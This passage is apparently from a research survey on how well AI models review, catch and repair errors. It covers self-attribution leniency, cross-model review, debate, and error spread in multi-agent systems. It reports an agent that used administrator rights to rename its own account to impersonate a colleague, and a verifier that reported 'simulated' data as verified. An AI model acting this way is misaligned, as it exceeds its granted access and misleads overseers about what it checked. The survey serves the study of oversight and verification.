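*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate work more leniently when it appears earlier in the same conversation. Ten models rated code and other actions. In the main coding test, a model rated its own patch in the same reply as the patch, in the next turn of the conversation, or in a new conversation where a user's message contained the patch.

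The researchers used a score called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated patches that passed the benchmark's tests from patches that failed. AUROC is the probability that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.99 for reviews in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Reviewing in the original conversation mainly raised the ratings of wrong patches. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

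Developers can easily overlook this problem. A model scored 0.99 when rating another model's patches, even if the conversation presented them as its own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of code it didn't write would therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own work.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a much weaker benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Five errors were planted in each, and the same model then reviewed the pieces under four conditions.

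| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Share of findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the work, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| The whole production session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The whole production session and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a score that combines the two columns, a review in a new session with only the work clearly beat a second review in the original session, but it did not clearly beat a single review there. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that conclusion after excluding one run whose records could not be confirmed as unedited model output.

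The two experiments may disagree because Song's errors were planted. A fresh conversation helps by removing the reasoning that led the worker to its mistake, but Song's worker had not made these mistakes, so its session contained no such reasoning. Khullar and colleagues used patches that the models had got wrong themselves, so their result is the better guide to an agent's own errors.

Omissions were also much harder to catch than factual errors in Song's experiment. The reviewer given only the work in a new session found 48% of the factual errors but 19% of the important omissions. The reported share of findings that matched planted errors may understate how many findings were correct, because a real error that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm.

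### The same text under another name

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) left the worker's conversation in place and changed only who appeared to have written the error, giving models identical mistakes either as their own output or as text from outside. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, its measure of how far correction falls short when the mistake appears to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake restored much of the missing correction, so the models could correct such errors but didn't start doing so on their own.

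In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then presented the same claim verbatim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten combinations, presenting the claim in at least one of these other forms significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim in its own reasoning but rejected it 87% of the time as a memory entry. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 53% to 93%.

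To check whether part of the gain came from simply drawing attention to the claim, the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning. This added only about 7 points for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 53 points from labeling the claim as memory in the main test. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to reject the claim.

This is weaker evidence of better checking than the large gains suggest. The final answers did not improve significantly, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. The researchers selected problems on which the model had at first ignored the planted claim. Every repeated claim was wrong, so the main test can't show whether the new label also makes models reject correct claims. The effect may also be smaller in models that reason at length before answering. In a small test,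 one such model, DeepSeek-R1, rejected the wrong claim every time under every label.

Telling a model who wrote a text seems to matter much less than where the text appears. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch, or that another model had, usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Telling a checker to "imagine a colleague wrote this" is therefore unlikely to substitute for starting a new conversation. Presenting work as trustworthy can also make a model more likely to accept errors. When Chen, Su and colleagues told a model to treat the memory entry as true and not to verify it, the model adopted the wrong claim in 70% of cases, up from 3.3%.

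### A different model

Khullar and colleagues found this leniency mostly in cases where a model rated its own code, so using a different model as the checker removes most of it. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and also found that a checker from another model family works better. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems, and less on questions that test knowledge. One likely reason is that a checker can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned.

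Different models from one developer can miss many of the same errors. In the Django study, Opus at medium effort caught 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort caught 27, but 22 of these were the same patches. Together they caught 34, compared with about 42 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was 0.57. The disputed labels may account for some of this correlation, since both models would be right to accept a patch that only an overly strict test rejects.

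### Debate between checkers

When two checkers disagree, one of them is right, so a judge who always picked the right one would catch more errors than either checker alone. In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) calculated that such a judge could remove more than 30% of the errors when the checkers are GPT-4 and Llama-2. The gain would be close to zero for Llama-2 and its successor Llama-3.1.

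In a competitive debate, two checkers each argue for an assigned verdict and a third model acts as judge. Researchers tested this on a benchmark of real mistakes by language models, with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini as debaters. Debate performed up to 15% worse than a single checker. In most cases, a larger share of the flagged errors were real, but the detection rate fell sharply. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements, made overconfident claims and distracted the judge with side issues.

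The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation. If each debater looks for the most persuasive case for its side, whether or not that side is right, a perfect judge learns nothing from the debate and should go back to the debaters' original reasoning. Real judges are imperfect and may side with the better debater.

Their alternative, ColMAD, tells the checkers to fill the gaps in each other's analysis. Each checker must quote its evidence, name a possible flaw in its own claim and state how confident it is. A program compares the quotes with the source text. ColMAD did up to 4% better than a single checker, though some of that gain may come from the added requirements rather than the instruction to cooperate.

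Agents that cooperate can also talk one another into the same mistake. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu had groups of open-weight models discuss multiple-choice questions. On a test of popular misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the correct answer 71% to 100% of the time, and groups that started mostly wrong reached it at most 32% of the time. The dividing line between these outcomes was a little under 40% of agents correct at the start. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference. Groups of mixed models scored 60% to 66%, below the 71% to 77% of their best member.

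Hu shows why it is difficult to let agents change their answers while blocking the changes that make things worse. A change does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter would have to identify which original answers were right. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched after seeing three other agents choose the reverse. The best available signals of whether a model had been right had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.89, and Hu estimates that a filter would need about 0.96 to prevent the agents from converging on a shared error.

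Avoiding an artificial consensus did help. Models abandoned a correct answer about 2.2 times as often when a panel unanimously gave a wrong answer as when the panel was split. This is a reason to collect each checker's verdict before any discussion. Both debate studies used models that are now old, and many of the models in Hu's study were also small, so current models may be harder to sway.

### Running tests and consulting sources

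A test result or a reference source can correct a mistake that every model in a group shares. Of the 232 reviews in the Django study that rejected a patch, 216 supported the rejection with a demonstration, such as a specific input and the wrong output the patch produced. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, R2E-Gym, in which checkers that run code and checkers that only read it had different strengths and worked best together.

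Giving the checker new information has the strongest support of these ways to make it different. The results for OpenAI's code reviewer, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* and Polat and colleagues' database checker all support this. Song also cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found no earlier case of models successfully correcting themselves using only feedback from prompted models, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

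Using a different model in a fresh conversation has the next strongest support. The evidence from Lu and colleagues is broad, but other studies of mixed model families found little benefit. Debate has the weakest support because its best result is a small gain and its failures are larger than that gain.

Reviewers with access to tools don't always use them well. At low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews and Sonnet ran none in 34. Even when a reviewer does run tests, they will pass despite the error if it overlooks the same unusual input as the worker.

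### How test cases affect the detection rate

The detection rates in these experiments range from about a quarter of errors to nearly all of them, but the experiments used different models and different kinds of errors. Khullar and colleagues' reviewers almost perfectly distinguished correct patches from ones that failed the benchmark's ordinary tests. The reviewers in the Django study did far worse on patches that had already passed those tests. A company that runs ordinary tests before its AI review should expect detection rates closer to those in the Django study, because the tests will have removed many of the easy errors.

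The reviewers may also have memorized public benchmarks during training. To measure this, Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the problem descriptions and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the descriptions, and for 38 of 67 problems it reproduced all such lines.

Remembering the fix did not seem to help the reviewer. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it fully recalled, compared with 31% for problems whose fix it recalled only in part. It may accept patches that resemble the fix it remembers without checking them against the problem, or the problems it remembers best may be harder to review. On a company's private code, which the model was not trained on, the detection rate could be higher or lower than on Django.

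## Experiments on whether detected errors get fixed

Early experiments suggested that the main difficulty was finding errors, and that models could fix them once they were found. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models of the time struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models generally failed to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases, but improved on all five kinds of task when told where a mistake was. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that correction worked well where reliable outside feedback was available. In newer experiments with agents, however, repair often fails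 even after a correct warning.

### Agents that check their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured detection and repair separately in ten agents that work by typing terminal commands. Each agent checked its own work. The agents attempted 89 tasks three times each. For each attempt, AI judges identified when the agent first had a complete solution and recorded whether its next checks exposed an error. The researchers then recreated the computer's state at that moment and ran the official tests to see whether the first solution was right.

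The agents almost always checked their work. Their checks exposed an error in 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents fixed 49% of those errors, so about 30% of wrong solutions were both caught and fixed. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. Passing a check was much weaker evidence that a solution was right, since only 52% of the solutions that passed were right.

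| Agent | First solution right | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors fixed | Wrong solutions caught and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 37% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 30% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The stronger agents caught a smaller share of their wrong solutions, perhaps because their errors were subtler, but fixed a far larger share of the ones they caught.

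The 30% understates how often the agents recovered, because the judges classified only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5's first solution was right 49% of the time and its final one 79% of the time, so at least 58% of its wrong first solutions must have ended up right, compared with the 37% in the table. Later checks and changes presumably account for the difference. The three judges were also right only 77% to 87% of the time on a sample of attempts that people reviewed.

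Luo and colleagues also found that training can improve repair. They let a smaller model produce a solution, then had a stronger model take over the same session to check and fix it. Training three Qwen models on these continuations raised their success rates by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training them on the stronger model's complete demonstrations of the same tasks raised success rates by 1 to 9 points and made all three models worse at a different set of programming tasks. A likely explanation is that complete demonstrations show the stronger model repairing its own mistakes, which differ from the smaller model's. Part of the benefit came from better first solutions rather than better checking and repair.

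### When the reviewer rewrites the work

A separate reviewer can also make the repair itself. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 medium and hard problems from recent programming contests. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to submit a final program, either the original draft or a new version.

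| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Right before review | Right after review | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 10% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 9% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 29% |

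The last column applies the break-even rule. The share of wrong drafts fixed is d·r, and the share of correct drafts broken is f·h. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 30% of the wrong ones and broke 12% of the correct ones. The review would therefore improve accuracy only if more than 12 / (30 + 12), or about 29%, of the drafts were wrong, but fewer than 9% were. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it fixed 79% of the wrong ones and broke 6% of the correct ones, which gives a break-even rate of about 7%. GPT-5.5 got 28% of its drafts wrong, so the review helped a great deal.

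These rates depend on which model wrote the draft as well as which model reviewed it. Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's wrong drafts but only 30% of its own. GPT-5.5 broke 7% of its own correct drafts and 12% of Claude's. Someone who measured GPT-5.5 only on its own drafts and assumed the same rates for Claude's would have predicted a loss in accuracy of about one percentage point. The actual loss was 8.6 points.

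The sample is also small. Claude wrote only ten wrong drafts, and GPT-5.5 fixed three of them, so the true repair share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. That uncertainty alone puts the break-even rate between 16% and 65%. GPT-5.5's review more clearly did harm, because it broke 13 correct drafts and fixed only three wrong ones, which is unlikely to be chance. The experiment does not establish which order of the two models is better, because the difference between the two orders' final scores (89.7% and 82.8%) was not statistically significant.

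Xiang and colleagues read some of the reviews to see what went wrong. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with one that failed, and in another it deleted a condition that protected against an unusual input. The helpful changes they describe were mostly smaller, although they did not count how often each model rewrote a draft. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that free rewriting does more harm than limited edits. Some fixes had little to do with reasoning. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading GPT-5.5's program.

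The prompt may have encouraged needless changes, because it didn't have the reviewer decide whether the draft needed any before writing a final program. A reviewer that could approve a draft unchanged might break fewer working drafts. Letting the reviewer run tests would probably help too.

None of the reviewed combinations did better than Claude working alone, which got 91.4% of problems right at 23 cents per problem. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, 89.7% were right, at 44 cents per problem. A company that can use either model for either job may therefore do better by giving the task to the stronger model than by using it as the checker.

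### Correct warnings that change nothing

If the reviewer only gives advice, the worker has to act on it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured how often this happens on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in every role. They compared two ways of organizing the agents:

- In the pipeline, a planner breaks up the problem, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves the answer or sends it back with comments.
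- In the open discussion, three agents criticize and revise a shared answer, and all three must approve it before they submit it.

| | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Correct warnings that changed the next answer | 34% | 94% |
| Correct warnings that led to a repair | 5% | 29% |
| Wrongly flagged correct answers left unchanged | 92% | 71% |
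| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

Warnings were more often correct in the pipeline than in the open discussion, but the pipeline's executor ignored most of the correct ones. Out of 100 warnings in the pipeline, about 86 would be right, and the system would act on 29 of those. Out of 100 in the open discussion, about 64 would be right, and the system would act on 60 of those. The system also acted on more wrong warnings in the discussion, changing the answer after about 10 of 36, compared with about one of 14 in the pipeline.

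Correct warnings changed the answer 2.8 times as often in the discussion but led to repairs 5.6 times as often, so the changes must also have been right more often. Even so, most correct warnings in the discussion did not lead to a right answer.

The rules of the two systems explain part of the difference in how often criticism is acted on. In the discussion, agents use criticism to revise the answer, which everyone must then approve again, while the pipeline lets the executor read the advice and submit the same answer. In one pipeline run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the system still submitted the old one.

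Requiring the executor to acknowledge each warning lowered uptake from 34% to 17.5% and final accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%, apparently because the executor could satisfy the instruction without changing its answer. In another variant, Yang and colleagues put the reviewer's advice directly into the executor's working context. This raised accuracy to 86.3%, but uptake was 23%, below the ordinary pipeline's 34%. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that where the advice appears determines whether the executor follows it.

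A smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B showed the same split. The pipeline's warnings were right more often than the discussion's (88% against 72%), but the agents in the discussion acted on a far larger share of their warnings (74% against 9%). However, the ranking of the systems by final accuracy changed, so acting on more warnings doesn't guarantee the highest accuracy. With gpt-oss-120b, the open discussion also used about 50% more tokens per problem than the pipeline, and roughly 13 times as many as a single agent that could retry after a failure and reached 78.8% accuracy.

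### Mistakes that later work builds on

An error that nobody repairs does more damage if later work depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this with 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests grade its work on each request, but the agent never learns the result and receives the next request whether or not it passed. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests that still apply.

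Ten models attempted each chain eight times. On average they completed 51% of the chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. They completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. If failures were independent, 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the 20-request chains would have no failures, and the actual figure was 39%. The agents completed another 12% of chains after failing a request and happening to repair the failure before the end.

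When their own code was correct, agents built on it almost as well as on the developers' code. For every model, the success rates on the next request differed by less than four percentage points. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Some of these requests were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' correct code. Without outside help, the agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures.

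In one chain, GPT-5.6 used decorators to add three ways to register a command in a Python library, two of which also had to work on their own. The next request, handled in a new conversation, asked for a way to combine them. The agent saw that the code was recent and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It rewrote the code so that the combination worked, and its own tests passed. But two of the three no longer worked on their own, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

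For all but one model, the most common kind of failure was breaking something that the request did not mention. In 59% of the failed requests, the agent's own last tests had found nothing wrong.

#### Reviewers close to chance

To test whether a second agent would catch these mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed every implementation without knowing who had written it. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they were right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

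Seven reviewer models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models caught more of the errors but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct implementations. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 23% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. In the Django study, the same model caught 55% at high effort and rejected 6% of the correct ones. Its detection rate was possibly lower in this experiment because a reviewer who compares new code with the latest request may not test whether older features still work.

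Using a different model as the reviewer made the review stricter but not much more accurate, so the detection rate alone overstates the benefit. Each GPT model accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations and only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong implementations. But it also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct implementations, compared with 14% to 34% of its own.

#### What a warning adds

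Cuadron and Gupta also measured repair with a perfect checker. When a request failed the hidden tests, the agent received a message that outside verification had failed, and it had one chance to fix the code. Some agents received the bare message again after each failed repair, while others received the names of the failing tests. The researchers tried this both in the conversation where the agent had made the mistake and in a new one.

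| Share of failed requests repaired | GPT-5.6, same conversation | Kimi K3, same conversation | Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare message, one attempt | 30.0% | 29.5% | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Bare message, up to four attempts | 47.6% | 52.6% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Failing tests named, one attempt | 46.4% | 46.8% | 44.5% | 37.1% |

In the same conversation, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three attempts with the bare message, which didn't name them. In a new conversation, naming them once helped more than four attempts with the bare message. The agents had already tested their work and judged it correct, so the bare message gave them little information about what to fix, whereas the test names showed which behavior was wrong.

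Better localization therefore still helps current agents, consistent with what Tyen and colleagues found in 2023. But more than half of the mistakes remained even after the agents knew which tests had failed. A test's name identifies only a symptom, so the agent still has to find the fault and fix it without breaking anything else. Agents that knew the names also broke passing tests more often. In new conversations, about 12% of their repair attempts did so, compared with 5% to 7% after the bare message.

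The lower repair rates in new conversations suggest that agents repair code better when they still have the conversation in which they wrote it, although the table compares different models, which could also explain the difference. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, using a new conversation made reviewers less lenient. It may therefore be best to review the work in a new conversation and send the findings back to the original one for repair, but neither experiment tests that combination.

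A real reviewer would do worse than the perfect checker because it misses many mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 23% of wrong implementations as a reviewer. If a bare message in a new conversation then led to repairs at the rate in the table, about 4% of the mistakes would be both caught and fixed. This would rise to about 10% if the message identified the problem as precisely as a failing test does. The true figures might be somewhat higher, because errors that a reviewer notices may be easier to fix than the rest.

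These estimates are far below the 30% that Luo and colleagues measured, mainly because the two studies count different errors. Luo and colleagues count every error in an agent's first complete solution, including those that show up as soon as the agent runs the program. The errors in BOBA are those left after the agent has finished its own checks, much like the errors in the Django patches that had already passed ordinary tests.

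#### Effects on the whole chain

Sending the bare message after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from one percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and it was clearly above zero for seven of the ten models. But the share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

Successfully repairing a mistake seems to stop it from causing later failures. In tests with five models that continued in the same conversation, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repaired mistake and 23% to 31% of the time after an unrepaired one. Some of this difference may be because repairs succeed more often in easier projects.

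The researchers also tested false alarms by sending the same message after some correct requests. In the same conversation, about 98% of the needless repair attempts left the code working. Flagging one correct request in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, but flagging half of the correct requests removed most of the benefit of the messages. GPT-5.6 completed 44% of these chains with no messages, 60% with accurate messages, and 47% when the researchers also flagged half of its correct requests.

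Under the precision condition from the theory of break-even, a flag is worth acting on if the chance that it is right exceeds h / (r + h). For GPT-5.6 in the same conversation, *r* is 30% and *h* is about 1.4%, so acting on flags is worthwhile even if only 5% of them are right. Even an inaccurate checker could therefore improve the code, but it would waste a lot of work. When half of the correct requests were falsely flagged, the needless repairs took 34% of all the model's calls.

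False alarms did more harm in new conversations, where needless repairs broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases. For Claude Opus 5.5, *h* was between 4.5% and 9.5% and *r* was 16.8%, so between about 21% and 36% of flags would have to be right for repairs to fix as much as they break. The same checker can therefore be useful or harmful depending on whether the agent still has the conversation in which it wrote the code.

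The results come from Python projects, many of them small, with requests that an AI model wrote from the developers' tests. Code can pass those tests without doing everything a user would want. But the tests provide a check on each repair that doesn't depend on the worker's or the reviewer's judgment.

### Settings where repair usually works

Roy and Singh (2026) report much better results in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*. One agent reads an application for business insurance and recommends whether to accept it, and a second agent, the critic, challenges the recommendation. The first agent then revises its work once before a human underwriter decides. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 500 test cases, the critic caught 87% of the real issues, and the revisions corrected 91% of the issues the critic flagged.

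The system halved the number of wrong recommendations, raising the share of correct ones from 92% to 96%, although the 87% and 91% figures together would imply that it caught and fixed 79% of errors. The results differ probably because those two figures count issues, most of which do not make the recommendation wrong. The critic raised an average of 2.3 issues in each of about 225 cases (45% of the 500), or more than 500 issues in total, while only about 40 recommendations were wrong to begin with. An unsupported detail or a missing source can be a real issue, and easy to correct, without affecting whether the insurer should accept the application.

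The 91% may also leave out issues the first agent ignored, because only 78% of the critic's flags led to a revision. The reported 12% false positive rate means about one flag in eight was wrong. It is not the false alarm rate *f*, so it can't go directly into the break-even formula.

The task also makes repair easier than in BOBA. The system gives both agents the relevant passages of the insurer's rules, and the critic checks each stated fact against the application. Its comments often contain the correction, which gives the first agent much more to work with than a message that verification has failed. In one case, the first agent recommended insuring an apartment building that still had its original 1970 wiring. The critic cited the rule on electrical systems in older buildings, and the first agent added a condition that the owner update the wiring within a year.

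The critic helped most on complex cases, where correct recommendations rose from 85% to 93%, compared with a rise from 98% to 99% on simple cases. The test cases were curated and tidier than real applications, and Roy and Singh describe their results as upper bounds on performance in practice. Halving the wrong recommendations is still a substantial benefit, and this reduction is the figure to compare with repair rates in other studies.

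Repair was also easy on the 31 short mathematics problems in *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026). The researchers secretly replaced one result from a calculation tool with a plausible wrong value. Without an extra check, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 82%. A compulsory second look before submitting raised both to 100%. Restarting the problem after noticing a false result worked in all 81 gradable attempts.

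These conditions favored repair because the models could have solved most of the problems without the tool, and the tool gave a false result only once, so repeating the calculation gave the right value. The check also had to be compulsory. When the agents could choose whether to consult a separate reviewer, they did in only 7 of 54 cases with a false result, and accuracy stayed at about 80%.

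## Systems of many agents: finding an error and undoing its effects

Repeating a calculation repairs an error if nothing else has used the result. In a system of many agents, others may already have copied the result, planned around it or acted on it outside the system. An agent that fixes only its own output leaves those copies, plans and actions uncorrected.

### An error in 40 places

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's contract and records a monthly fee of $5,400 instead of $4,500. It passes the figure to three other agents, which handle payments, budgets and purchasing. Each of them passes it to three more, and each of those to another three. After these three handoffs, 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents have the wrong fee.

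A single alarm is enough to reveal the error. If each of the 40 places has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%. A full repair requires a successful correction in every place. If each correction has a 90% chance of success, again independently, the probability that all 40 succeed is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, and on average four places keep the wrong fee.

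| Handoffs so far | Places with the error | Chance of at least one alarm | Chance of a full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 34% | 66% |
| 2 | 13 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 40 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

As an error spreads with each handoff, it becomes easier to notice but harder to remove completely. Once it has reached 40 places, a 5.6% chance of detection at each place is enough for a 90% chance of noticing it at least once, but a 90% chance of removing it everywhere requires a 99.7% success rate at each place.

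The high detection rate is useful only if false alarms are rare. If each place raised a false alarm 1% of the time, a third of correct figures would set off at least one. If each did so 10% of the time, correct figures would set off alarms just as often as wrong ones.

Detection also falls if the agents miss the same errors. Suppose half of all errors escape every agent, and each of the 40 places has a 20% chance of noticing any other error. The average detection rate is still 10%, but the chance that at least one place raises an alarm drops from 98.5% to 50%. If all 40 places always notice or miss the same errors, that chance drops to 10%. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that more capable models make this problem worse. It reports that groups of large models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost no errors, while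 small models stayed more independent.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how an error planted in one agent's instructions spreads, and finds that an agent is more likely to adopt the error when several other agents repeat it. If an agent has a 30% chance of accepting the wrong fee from any one other agent, it has a 66% chance of accepting it from at least one of three, even though all three copied the same source.

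Correlation has the opposite effect on repair. If a correction works everywhere 90% of the time and nowhere the other 10%, the chance of a full repair is 90%, compared with 1.5% with independent corrections. This can happen when every agent looks up the fee in one shared record each time it needs it, because correcting that record corrects every later use. However, agents that read the same record are also more likely to miss the same error, so the chance of an alarm could be anywhere from 10% to 98.5%.

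Correcting the record also doesn't change work that agents have already done. If ten agents have already put the wrong fee into reports or payments, a full repair takes eleven corrections, one to the record and one to each agent's work. If each correction independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of a full repair is 0.9¹¹, or 31%.

### What a complete repair involves

Someone first has to trace the wrong fee to its origin. The payments agent may raise the alarm, but correcting the fee there leaves the original record wrong, and the agent may read that record again next month.

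Finding everything based on the error is harder than finding copies of it. A search for "5,400" will not find an annual budget of $64,800 or a decision to drop the supplier because it seemed too expensive. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. Anyone who later finds a bad record can then list the actions that need attention.

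The agents' shared memory and messages need correcting too. After the stored fee is changed, an agent may still have the old message in its conversation or be about to read it. The agents therefore need to be told that the earlier figure was wrong, and they may have to stop writing to the shared memory until the correction is complete, so that none of them copies the old figure back.

Some effects of an error lie outside the system of agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back or withdrawn the message.

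An action that can't be reversed can sometimes be compensated for by a further action that offsets its effects, such as a refund or a correction sent after a misleading email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and requiring explicit authorization for those that are not. It also warns that compensation gets harder when several agents act at once. For example, if the purchasing agent has changed an order because of the overpayment, a refund alone leaves the order wrong.

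The agent that finds an error may not have the authority to fix it. A budget agent that notices the wrong fee probably shouldn't be able to rewrite contracts or move money. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, treats compensation as a new action that needs its own authorization. This requirement prevents a mistaken alarm from setting off a series of harmful "corrections", but authorization takes time, during which other agents may keep using the wrong fee.

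Rechecking the repairs and retrying those that failed can make a full repair much more likely. If each attempt has a 90% chance of fixing a place that is still wrong, a second round raises the chance that all 40 are right from 1.5% to 67%, and a third raises it to 96%. But this requires a reliable way to tell which repairs failed and a complete list of the places, since more rounds will not fix a place that the list leaves out.

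### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026. In most of the runs, teams of agents tried to answer research questions. A separate instance of Claude read each run and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, how it spread, what contradicted it and how the agents responded. The researchers did not have people repeat the annotation to measure agreement.

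| What happened | Failed runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong | 29 (31%) |
| The agents responded, usually with a new plan or another attempt | 34 |
| The response removed part of the faulty information | 4 |
| The response removed all of it | 0 |
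| Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough | 35 (37%) |

In 41 runs, an agent received the contrary evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Similarly, the Claude reviewers in the Django study sometimes described a defect and then accepted the patch.

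The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble. For instance, an agent stuck in a loop would make a new plan based on the same false belief and enter a slightly different loop.

The study shows what unrepaired errors look like, but the zero in the table is not an estimate of how often agents repair their errors. The sample contains only failures, and teams that removed their errors in time would often have completed the task. Some of the failed runs did include earlier errors that the agents repaired before a different one caused the failure.

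Restoring an agent's earlier state would have failed in 56 runs because the error lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have made the same mistake again. In the remaining four runs, the error had spread to information shared with other agents.

By Claude's assessment, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have addressed the error in 74% of the runs, and checking the agents' beliefs against their surroundings could have done so in 43%, but nobody reran the agents with these checks. The study also can't show how well compensation works, because in 92 runs no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system.

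### Naming the agent and step responsible

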